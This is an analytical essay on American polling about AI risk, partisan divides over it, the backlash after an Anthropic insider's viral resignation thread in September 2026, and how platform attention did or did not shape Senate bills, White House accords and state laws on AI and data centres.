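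Opposition to data centres was seven in ten in Gallup's spring poll, nearly two-thirds in YouGov's at the end of August, and 57% in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* in November. These figures don't establish that opposition fell over the year, or that the thread failed to stop a decline, because Rasmussen surveys voters, Gallup and YouGov survey Americans in general, and each company chooses its own wording and samples. The only fair comparison is with the same company's earlier poll. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found a majority of voters opposed in early July, so a majority was opposed both before and after the thread.

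Even with perfect polls before and after, it would be hard to isolate the effect of one post. In the same three weeks, Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman and Musk agreed with him, Trump rejected the idea, and candidates in the midterm elections argued about data centres. If the share saying "too fast" had jumped from 55% to 64%, any of these could have caused it, and so could the incidents over the summer that made Coxon's warning newsworthy. A better design would interview the same people before and after, and compare those who had seen the thread with those who had not. But people who follow AI news are more likely to have seen it, and may have been changing their minds anyway.

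A real effect could also be too small for polls to detect. If the thread and the coverage of it reached half of American adults, and 4% of them switched to thinking that AI is developing too fast, the national figure would rise by two points. (Both numbers are invented, but a shift of four points is about what an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would produce.) AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the margin for the difference between two such polls is about 4.1 points (the square root of 2.9² + 2.9²). A pair of ordinary polls would probably miss a two-point rise, even though it represents more than 5 million adults.

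## Does debate on platforms divide people along party lines over AI risk?

A national average can hide opposite shifts in opinion within the two parties, even in a poll large enough to detect them. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But between those years, distrust fell by seven points among Republicans and rose by six among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

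Party polarisation over AI risk is growth in the gap between the views of different parties' supporters. Measuring it is fairly easy, but finding out whether debate on platforms causes it is much harder. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Political scientists often describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Party leaders take opposite sides on an issue that had not divided their supporters.
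2. Supporters adopt their own leaders' position, either because they trust them or because they want to agree with their own side. The leader's statement works as an elite cue, a signal that tells supporters which position to take.
3. Ranking software favours posts that provoke a response, so each side often sees the most extreme or insulting people on the other. It comes to associate the opposing position with people it dislikes.

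Leaders can also take cues from their supporters. Barberá and colleagues found that members of Congress followed their own supporters' discussions on Twitter more than they led them, so a leader's cue may repeat what supporters already think.

Dislike of the other party, which researchers call affective polarisation, can exist without disagreement about AI policy. A Republican and a Democrat can want the same safety tests for AI and each refuse to let the other's party run them. A party gap in polls may also reflect occupation. If writers fear chatbots more than programmers do, and are more likely to be Democrats, a poll will show a party gap that has little to do with politicians.

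### The party gap in American polls

The table shows how the partisan gap has changed on four questions that pollsters have repeated. The last column is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a positive number means Democrats were more worried or distrustful. For the extinction question, YouGov compared conservatives and liberals instead.

| What people said | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Difference in points |
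|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | −1 |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | +12 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | −16 |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | +13 |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | 45% (conservatives) | 42% (liberals) | −3 |
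| | 2026 | 44% (conservatives) | 61% (liberals) | +17 |

The figures on concern come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and those on extinction from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. On all four questions, Democrats or liberals became more wary relative to the other side, by 13 to 29 points. Pew found the parties equally concerned in 2025, but answers to the other three questions suggest that Democrats were overtaking Republicans rather than that the two sides were reaching agreement.

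Later polls fit that reading. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast in late September 2026, a gap of 22 points. YouGov polls found a gap of nine points in early May (77% against 68%; YouGov, 2026) and five points three weeks later (71% against 66%; YouGov, 2026). The pollsters draw their samples differently, so these figures do not prove that the gap grew over the summer. But Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose seven points in two years, and rose more among Democrats (ten points) and liberals (13 points).

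The parties also look much further apart when pollsters count only the most worried answer. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in late September. Most people in both parties see a risk, and the widening gap is mainly over how serious it is.

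Party also explains little about any one person's opinion. Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 AI-related worries and found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern. Its model, which included personal characteristics such as gender and spirituality, explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Even with a 20-point gap between the parties, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican may well agree, and members of the same party may disagree.

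### Agreement on safeguards, division over their cost

The parties are much closer on what the government should do. Among 1,007 likely voters in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for AI, and 72% of each wanted mandatory safety tests before release. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a survey from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which two in three Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with similar shares in each party.

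These questions make agreement easy because they mention a safeguard but no drawback. Few people would object to an off switch. Differences appear when a question mentions another country. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China.

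A Fox News (2026) survey in May found voters almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. Amodei's plan includes international agreements, so a slowdown that both parties' voters support in principle could depend on a step they disagree on.

In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans and Democrats gave similar weight to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm. Voters have disagreed about trade, foreign policy and the environment for decades, so much of the party gap on AI may come from these older disputes.

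### Do supporters copy their leaders?

Polls record what a party's supporters think but not whom they got their views from, which an experiment can test. In a study published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students welfare proposals and varied which party supposedly backed them. Liberal students supported a harsh programme if they believed Democrats favoured it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they believed Republicans did. Both groups attributed their choices to the content of the proposals.

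Researchers could use the same design for AI by describing one bill on safety tests to several thousand people, telling a random half that Trump supports it and the other half that Bernie Sanders does. Any difference in support among Republicans would then come from the name. Adding a third group that hears no name would show whether people were moving towards their own leader or away from the other side's. Without such results, the case for elite cues on AI rests on timing and comparisons between groups.

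Trump has dismissed the fear of extinction, so if conservatives simply copied him, their concern about it should have fallen, but it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's later poll may have been too early to reflect Trump's strongest statements, which followed Coxon's thread in September. Without his reassurance, conservatives might also have become more worried, as liberals did.

The change of president is a simpler explanation for some of the gap. Trump returned to office in January 2025, between Pew's two surveys on confidence in regulation. In the second survey, Republicans were more confident than before that the government could regulate AI, and Democrats were less confident. Most likely, people were judging who ran the government, which is closer to dislike of the other party than to disagreement about AI. Anderson and Bishop found another sign of this in March 2025, when 54%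 of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

Opinions of AI companies followed a similar course. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, reported in May that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of these companies in 2024, but that Democrats' opinions had since become much worse and Republicans' had improved. These gaps opened before the September 2026 arguments on X, which may have widened them but did not create them.

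The parties have also been slow to take clear positions. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes White House plans from earlier in 2026 to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. In mid-September, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argued that neither party was willing to campaign on voters' mistrust of AI companies.

Voters seem equally unsure whom to follow. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI. A leader's cue is likely to have less effect on supporters who do not trust the leader on that subject.

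### Who argued about ChatGPT

Research on an earlier debate, about ChatGPT, suggests that people on a platform can divide along lines other than party. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in the two months after its launch on 30 November 2022. An AI model classified the tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and agreed with human coders 87% of the time. It also inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles where possible, identifying an occupation for about 494,000 users.

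The researchers matched each occupation to an American database that rates how much mathematics, programming and writing a job requires. Each extra point of mathematical skill raised the odds of a positive rather than neutral tweet by about 9%, while an extra point of writing skill lowered them by about 10%. People in programming jobs joined the discussion sooner, and those in writing jobs later.

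On 10 December 2022, for example, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors responded angrily, complaining about ethics and the value of creative work. They had a direct interest in the issue whichever party they supported.

Users in countries that score high on individualism, a measure of how far people put personal goals before the group's, joined the discussion earlier and were more negative. The researchers, who had expected them to be more positive, suggest that these users saw ChatGPT as a threat to their autonomy or jobs, but did not test that explanation.

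The discussion became more critical over time, which the paper attributes mainly to new users joining rather than existing users changing their minds. For example, if 60 of the first 100 users were favourable and 40 of the next 100 were, the favourable share would fall from 60% to 50% without anyone changing their opinion. The paper found that later users were less positive, which supports this account. This is weaker evidence that early users kept their views, because the calculation used each person's average over the whole period instead of following their tweets from week to week.

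The study had no data on party, so it cannot show that politics was irrelevant. Only about a quarter of the tweets came from the United States, and praising a new chatbot is different from judging whether AI could kill everyone. On that second question, occupation may matter less. In a YouGov survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry feared that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. Democrats and Republicans differed more, at 46% and 37%.

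Polls conflict on whether young people, who get more of their news from platforms, are more worried than older people about the pace of AI. AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and over. In a YouGov poll at the end of May and start of June, 28% of people under 45 called the pace about right, compared with 18% of older people.

### The backlash of September 2026

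After Coxon's thread, the argument on X became much more openly political. Many accounts called AI safety a deception paid for by wealthy donors. Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a message from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out who was driving the backlash. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. His examples include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All of these had appeared before September, and each rose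 sharply after the thread.

An argument about liability law is a reason to oppose a bill, whereas conservatives can tell from the word "woke" which side their own group is on without having any opinion about AI. If attacks like "woke" were more common than legal arguments, the backlash could plausibly turn AI risk into a party issue. He does not report how many posts fell into each group.

Johnston concludes that people close to the industry or the White House generated or amplified much of the criticism. He names:

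- Leading the Future and one of its backers, Andreessen Horowitz
- Innovation Council Action, the advocacy group linked to David Sacks
- Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors
- the All-In podcast, of which Sacks is a co-host and which has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action.

The tie to Innovation Council Action is among the better supported, because Model Republic later connected the same group to some of the paid link campaigns on X. But "tied to" is a broad term. An investor in AI companies may attack regulation without being asked or paid, because regulation would lose them money.

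Johnston's method also limits his main claim, because he looked for accounts that were criticising AI safety. His data show that people with industry ties were among the loudest critics, but not what share of all criticism came from them or whether warnings about AI came from an equally small and well-connected group. To find out, he would need to collect posts on both sides and classify the accounts in the same way. A sharp rise in criticism after 8 September is not evidence of coordination either, since critics had something new to criticise.

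Model Republic has its own interest in the dispute, but Johnston admits that many well-funded groups publicise AI risk and that their critics are right to be suspicious of powerful interests. He also lists people who post heavily but have no known links to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger.

### The critics' own case

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) gives the fullest version of the accusation. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry", meaning the researchers, officials and nonprofits that worked against disinformation on social media. It argues that AI safety is becoming a similar network, in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise the alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators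 more power.

The foundation's main example is Aviv Ovadya, who has studied both fields. In 2021 Ovadya sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's account, such as holding posts back for seven days or limiting how often Trump could post. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for public participation in setting rules for AI. The foundation also objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the US government.

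These facts show that some people moved between the two fields, but they are weak evidence that AI safety is a deception. Someone's opinion on immigration has no bearing on whether a test of an AI model was sound. Federal funding is a poor sign of left-wing control in 2026, because Trump ran the federal government. A proposal about a politician's Facebook account is also different from a test of whether a model can break into a company's network.

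The foundation's point about incentives is stronger. Evaluators gain influence when people are afraid, and Karpf had also questioned the independence of evaluators working inside Anthropic. The foundation has incentives too, since it asks readers for donations and a new threat to free speech gives them a reason to give.

The comparison with social media may do more to divide the parties than any of the facts. Republicans had already taken a side in the dispute over moderation, so the comparison shapes their view of AI evaluators before they learn what evaluators do. Like Republicans, critics of the White House's plan for safety evaluations were afraid of what their opponents might do with this power. Platformer reported that they feared the Trump administration would use licensing for censorship.

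The two sides of the argument still do not divide neatly by party. Sanders and Luna, a Republican, both called for action after Coxon's thread. PulseAugur's *Trump's AI push meets conservative backlash over safety concerns*, a short item on a news aggregator, names Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer among conservatives who want stronger safeguards. Johnston found a few left-wing commentators, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss fears about safety as industry hype. Opposing AI companies is also different from fearing AI, since someone on the left may distrust OpenAI so much that they refuse to believe its warnings.

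Despite the backlash, just over half of Republicans still told AP-NORC in late September that AI was moving too fast. Some may never have seen the posts, and a few weeks is a short time for a new party line to spread.

British evidence points to a milder division. The research institute NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views tended to judge the benefits of several uses of AI more favourably. This suggests that political views and attitudes to AI are linked even in a country without Trump or an argument over effective altruism in its government, but it does not show that platforms created the link.

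### Comparison with climate change

Climate change started as an issue with little party division. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. An issue can therefore look bipartisan for years before the parties separate. Much of the separation over climate change happened before most people used social media, so platforms may speed up the process but aren't necessary for it.

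*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a poll by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, on concern about the environmental effects of AI and other polluting industries. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

Mixed messages from business may slow the partisan split over AI. On climate change, oil companies spent years casting doubt on the science, and Republican voters heard few business leaders contradict them. On AI, Musk and Altman have publicly backed a slower pace while industry money pays for messages against regulation, so Republicans who look to business for guidance will find conflicting views. The partisan gaps on the two issues also measure different things. The climate gap has lasted through several changes of president, whereas the gap in confidence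 about regulating AI reversed within two years, around a single election, and could reverse again if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

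## Does attention on platforms lead to AI policy?

Whether the parties agree about AI risk matters most when Congress has to vote on it. Policy uptake happens when an idea moves from public attention into hearings, bills, laws or official commitments, which differ greatly in force. A senator's post calling for action on AI doesn't change what any AI company has to do. Executives can be put under oath at a hearing, but a hearing doesn't set safety rules. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law, and a company can usually drop a voluntary commitment when it wants to.

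### Two models of attention and policy

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments act on some problems and ignore others. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop largely separately:

- a problem that officials recognise, often after a crisis
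- a proposal that specialists have already worked out
- political conditions that favour action, such as a new government or a change in public mood

Policy change becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so people who start drafting only when one opens are usually too late. Kingdon found that the media mattered less than he had expected. They came up as important in only about a quarter of his interviews, compared with more than four-fifths for interest groups. He thought reporters mostly amplified movements that had started elsewhere.

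The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of attention in a 1972 essay on environmental policy, *Up and Down with Ecology*. It has five stages:

1. A problem exists, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
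4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or another issue replaces it.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but offices and programmes that the government set up during the second stage often survive.

Downs thought that public attention rose and then faded mainly for problems that most people do not suffer from directly. Extinction risk fits that description much better than electricity prices do.

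Kingdon's model predicts that a viral warning can put AI on the agenda but will not determine the content of the law. It also predicts that any bill that moves quickly will resemble one that existed before the warning, and that it will fail if the president or the majority party opposes it, however many people saw the post. Downs's model predicts a burst of promises, then second thoughts about the cost, then silence. In Downs's model, a bill fails because the public loses interest, while in Kingdon's it can fail when interest is at its height.

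### The Senate bill after Coxon's thread

Coxon's thread appeared on 8 September 2026. Four days later, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the thread with getting three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill, which it said a decade of hearings had not done. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

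Senators Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on AI legislation before June 2025, when Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) described a bipartisan AI bill of theirs as past work. On 30 July 2026, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, 2026). Aides told Roll Call that the new bill built on one the pair had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

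On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Klobuchar's July timetable had implied roughly that date, so the thread isn't needed to explain the timing.

Cruz's involvement is harder to date. Klobuchar named only Thune in July, so the thread could have brought Cruz in. But he had other reasons to take part. His committee oversees the Commerce Department, which would enforce the law, and the draft included a limit on state AI laws, which he had wanted since 2025.

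The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so the best account of the contents comes from a Senate aide and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which republished the Reuters report, negotiators were discussing four main powers:

- The commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care.
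- The secretary could send government auditors to test the companies' products.
- The government could try to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

The reported draft is much narrower than the temporary ban Coxon had suggested, since it would not have stopped a company from training a more capable model. It looks like the work of people who had been negotiating about testing and liability for some time, as Kingdon's model predicts.

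The talks ran into trouble almost at once. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on 11 September that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Coxon's first post was still gaining millions of views a day, so a loss of public interest cannot explain the dispute. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported two days later that the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut".

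*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, and that Cruz said his committee could not consider the bill until after the election. AI companies may have contributed to the delay. An undated Newsquawk item, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, cites a report by the news site Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold. Anthropic reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders.

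Downs's third stage did appear within a week of the thread. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, after company leaders called for a slower pace. The next day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI development on the grounds that the United States would lose its lead over China. But opponents had been making that argument for years, so his statement does not show that the public had discovered a drawback it had overlooked.

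Without the thread, Thune and Klobuchar would very probably still have negotiated a bill in September, since Klobuchar had publicly announced the plan before Coxon resigned. The bill would probably still have stalled, though that is less certain. The thread may have added pressure to finish it, but it also prompted Trump to call fears about AI a "hoax", which made it riskier for Republican senators to support a bill. Nobody can tell which effect was larger.

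Even supporters of regulation cited more than insiders' warnings. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in which a coalition asked the Senate for binding standards, citing both the summer's incidents involving AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). Members of Congress were already acting on AI before the thread or the letter appeared. In July, lawmakers introduced several bills on advanced AI, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, planned to tell the Senate that the technology's effects "could be catastrophic", as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported.

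### What the White House did instead

On the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill, AI executives signed an accord with Trump at the White House on the safety of the most advanced models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

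The White House already had a voluntary scheme under way. Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, and by 27 July his administration had sent AI companies a draft of the required safety standards, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When demand for action rose in September, officials could use a proposal that companies had been discussing for two months, so some kind of voluntary agreement would probably have followed without the thread. The uproar probably had more influence on the public ceremony at the end of September, since Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders.

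In October Trump used his own platform, Truth Social, to announce a Super Intelligence Force. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that its head, Jay Clayton, promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the end of January 2027. The Federal Trade Commission also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. Subpoenas are compulsory, but they only require companies to hand over information.

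The new task force may be the kind of body that Downs expected to outlive public interest. By 4 December it had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. But a president can abolish a task force as easily as create one, just as Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI.

### What Congress had on the table in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the Transformer newsletter, counted three serious bills on advanced AI as of 4 December. The bill that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had been negotiating was not one of them.

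| Bill | Sponsors | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; power to block a release and to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A licence before any advanced model's release | Introduced |
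| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluation by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised text, without its original Republican co-leader |

All three would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The thread is one possible cause, along with the break-ins by AI agents, the election, and lobbying by groups that had opposed the override.

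The SAFE AI Act offers the best evidence that something a company leader published himself affected the wording of a bill. Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators and a slower pace, and less than three months later the draft contained both. But the drafters could have found these ideas elsewhere. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked in July for ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, and government inspectors already work inside banks. Without an account from the drafters, nobody can say whether they took the ideas from Amodei.

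The election changed the political conditions more than any post did. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a binding law would still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat agreed, up to four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

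Investigations face fewer obstacles than legislation because the majority party can start them alone. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises to investigate AI companies, data centres, Nvidia's chips and other subjects. Many hearings in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that a law was coming.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

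In 2025, opponents of the AI industry defeated a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. House Republicans had put it in a long budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, and few people noticed it until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, posted on X that she had not known it was there and would have voted against the bill if she had. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the alliance that followed, which included Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast.

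On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but the outcome had been close. Removal took a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats to the 47 held by Democrats and their allies. Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the provision's strongest Republican opponents. Together with all the Democrats and their allies, they would have made 51 votes.

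Cruz, who led the campaign for the moratorium, tried to win Blackburn over by agreeing to cut it to five years and add some exemptions. She withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours later, according to IAPP. Had she kept to it and nobody else changed sides, the amendment to remove the moratorium would have failed on a 50-50 tie. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have opposed the moratorium if their own vote had decided the matter.

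Woolf reports that the deal collapsed after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, but she had other reasons to change her mind. She had long campaigned for children's safety online, and she said the compromise could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported that seventeen Republican governors had asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. Blackburn had also written to Thune opposing it days before the vote.

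Greene's post mattered for a different reason. She had no vote in the Senate, but the amended bill had to return to the House, which passed it by 218 votes to 214. It would have failed on a tie if two supporters had switched sides. She was warning Republican leaders that they might lose a vote they needed, and the warning didn't depend on many voters reading the post. She could have given it by phone, but a public promise is harder to take back.

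The moratorium failed despite the industry's own advertising. American Edge, a group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on television and online advertisements for the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

Without platforms, the Senate might well have removed the moratorium anyway, because Hawley, Paul and Johnson opposed it on principle and governors had objected by letter. But the margin was so narrow that Bannon's intervention may have been decisive, and his influence depends heavily on his podcast audience. He intervened privately, so counting posts about the moratorium would miss his influence. This is the case in which a creator most plausibly changed the outcome, but stopping a provision is easier than passing one. Blackburn needed only to refuse a deal,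 whereas supporters of the 2026 Senate bill had to agree on every clause.

Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company* reported that Cruz was still pursuing a moratorium after the vote, and the limit on state laws discussed in the 2026 Senate talks would have achieved part of the same aim.

### Limits on data centres

Governments can limit data centres without creating a new regulator, because local councils already decide on land use and state regulators already set electricity prices. On Kingdon's account, that should make limits on data centres easier to pass than rules for AI models.

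States had started to act before opposition rose in 2026. In 2025 Oregon required utilities to charge data centres separately, so that households would not pay for the data centres' grid connections. Texas required large new data centres to be ready to cut their power use in an emergency. Both are binding laws that allow construction to continue. In April 2026 Maine's legislature went further and passed a pause on large new data centres until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying that she would have signed it with an exemption for a project in the town of Jay.

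The bill got that far five months before Coxon's thread, so the thread did not contribute to its progress. Smaller posts in which residents share noise recordings and electricity bills may have helped, but residents can also learn of a project from a planning notice or a local newspaper. The veto depended on one project in one town, and state politicians tend to hear about such projects directly. Platform attention was probably not necessary for the Oregon and Texas laws, which dealt mainly with the grid and its costs. Whether it was necessary in Maine is much less certain, and anything better than a guess would require interviews with legislators.

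The elections gave opponents more influence. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In a CBS exit poll, substantial majorities in every closely fought Senate state opposed a data centre in their own community, and those opponents leaned Democratic. NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so its poll cannot separate concern about data centres from other worries about AI. Voters also tend to name an issue as important when candidates have spent months talking about it.

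### Letters, summits and state laws

Other campaigns went mainly through officials, experts and the press. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. No government imposed a pause. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed two months after the letter, and about a week later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that created no legal duties. Britain also set up a government institute to test AI models, and the institute still operates.

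Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with several achievements of that period, including the institute, an American executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also notes that these achievements proved fragile.

| Policy | Main route | Binding? | Without platform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit and testing institute, 2023 | Open letters, press coverage and government advisers | No | Probably similar, since the prime minister and his advisers drove both |
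| US executive order, October 2023 | Officials and experts | Partly, until Trump cancelled it in January 2025 | Very probably the same |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European institutions, from a proposal made in 2021 | Yes, though the EU has planned to weaken and delay parts of it | Very probably passed, perhaps with weaker rules for chatbots |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | State senator, expert report and negotiations with companies | Yes | Probably passed |
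| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | State legislators, then negotiations with the governor | Yes | Probably passed |
| Illinois' SB 315, July 2026 | State legislators, with Anthropic's support | Yes | Probably passed |

The judgments in the last column are inferences. Those about state laws are the least certain, because public concern about AI may have made legislators more willing to vote for the laws. The 2023 letters also circulated widely on platforms, so they are not purely a product of the press.

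The most useful comparison is between two AI safety bills in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, after company leaders and researchers argued fiercely over it in public, partly on X. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their report to write SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 attracted less attention and became law, but it was also milder, so the difference in attention may not be the reason it passed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

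The July 2026 letter from AI company employees had not led to a law by December. Its signatories had unusual authority because they worked for competing companies, but they published it in a month dominated by AI break-ins. Any influence it had on the SAFE AI Act is hard to separate from that of Amodei's essay.

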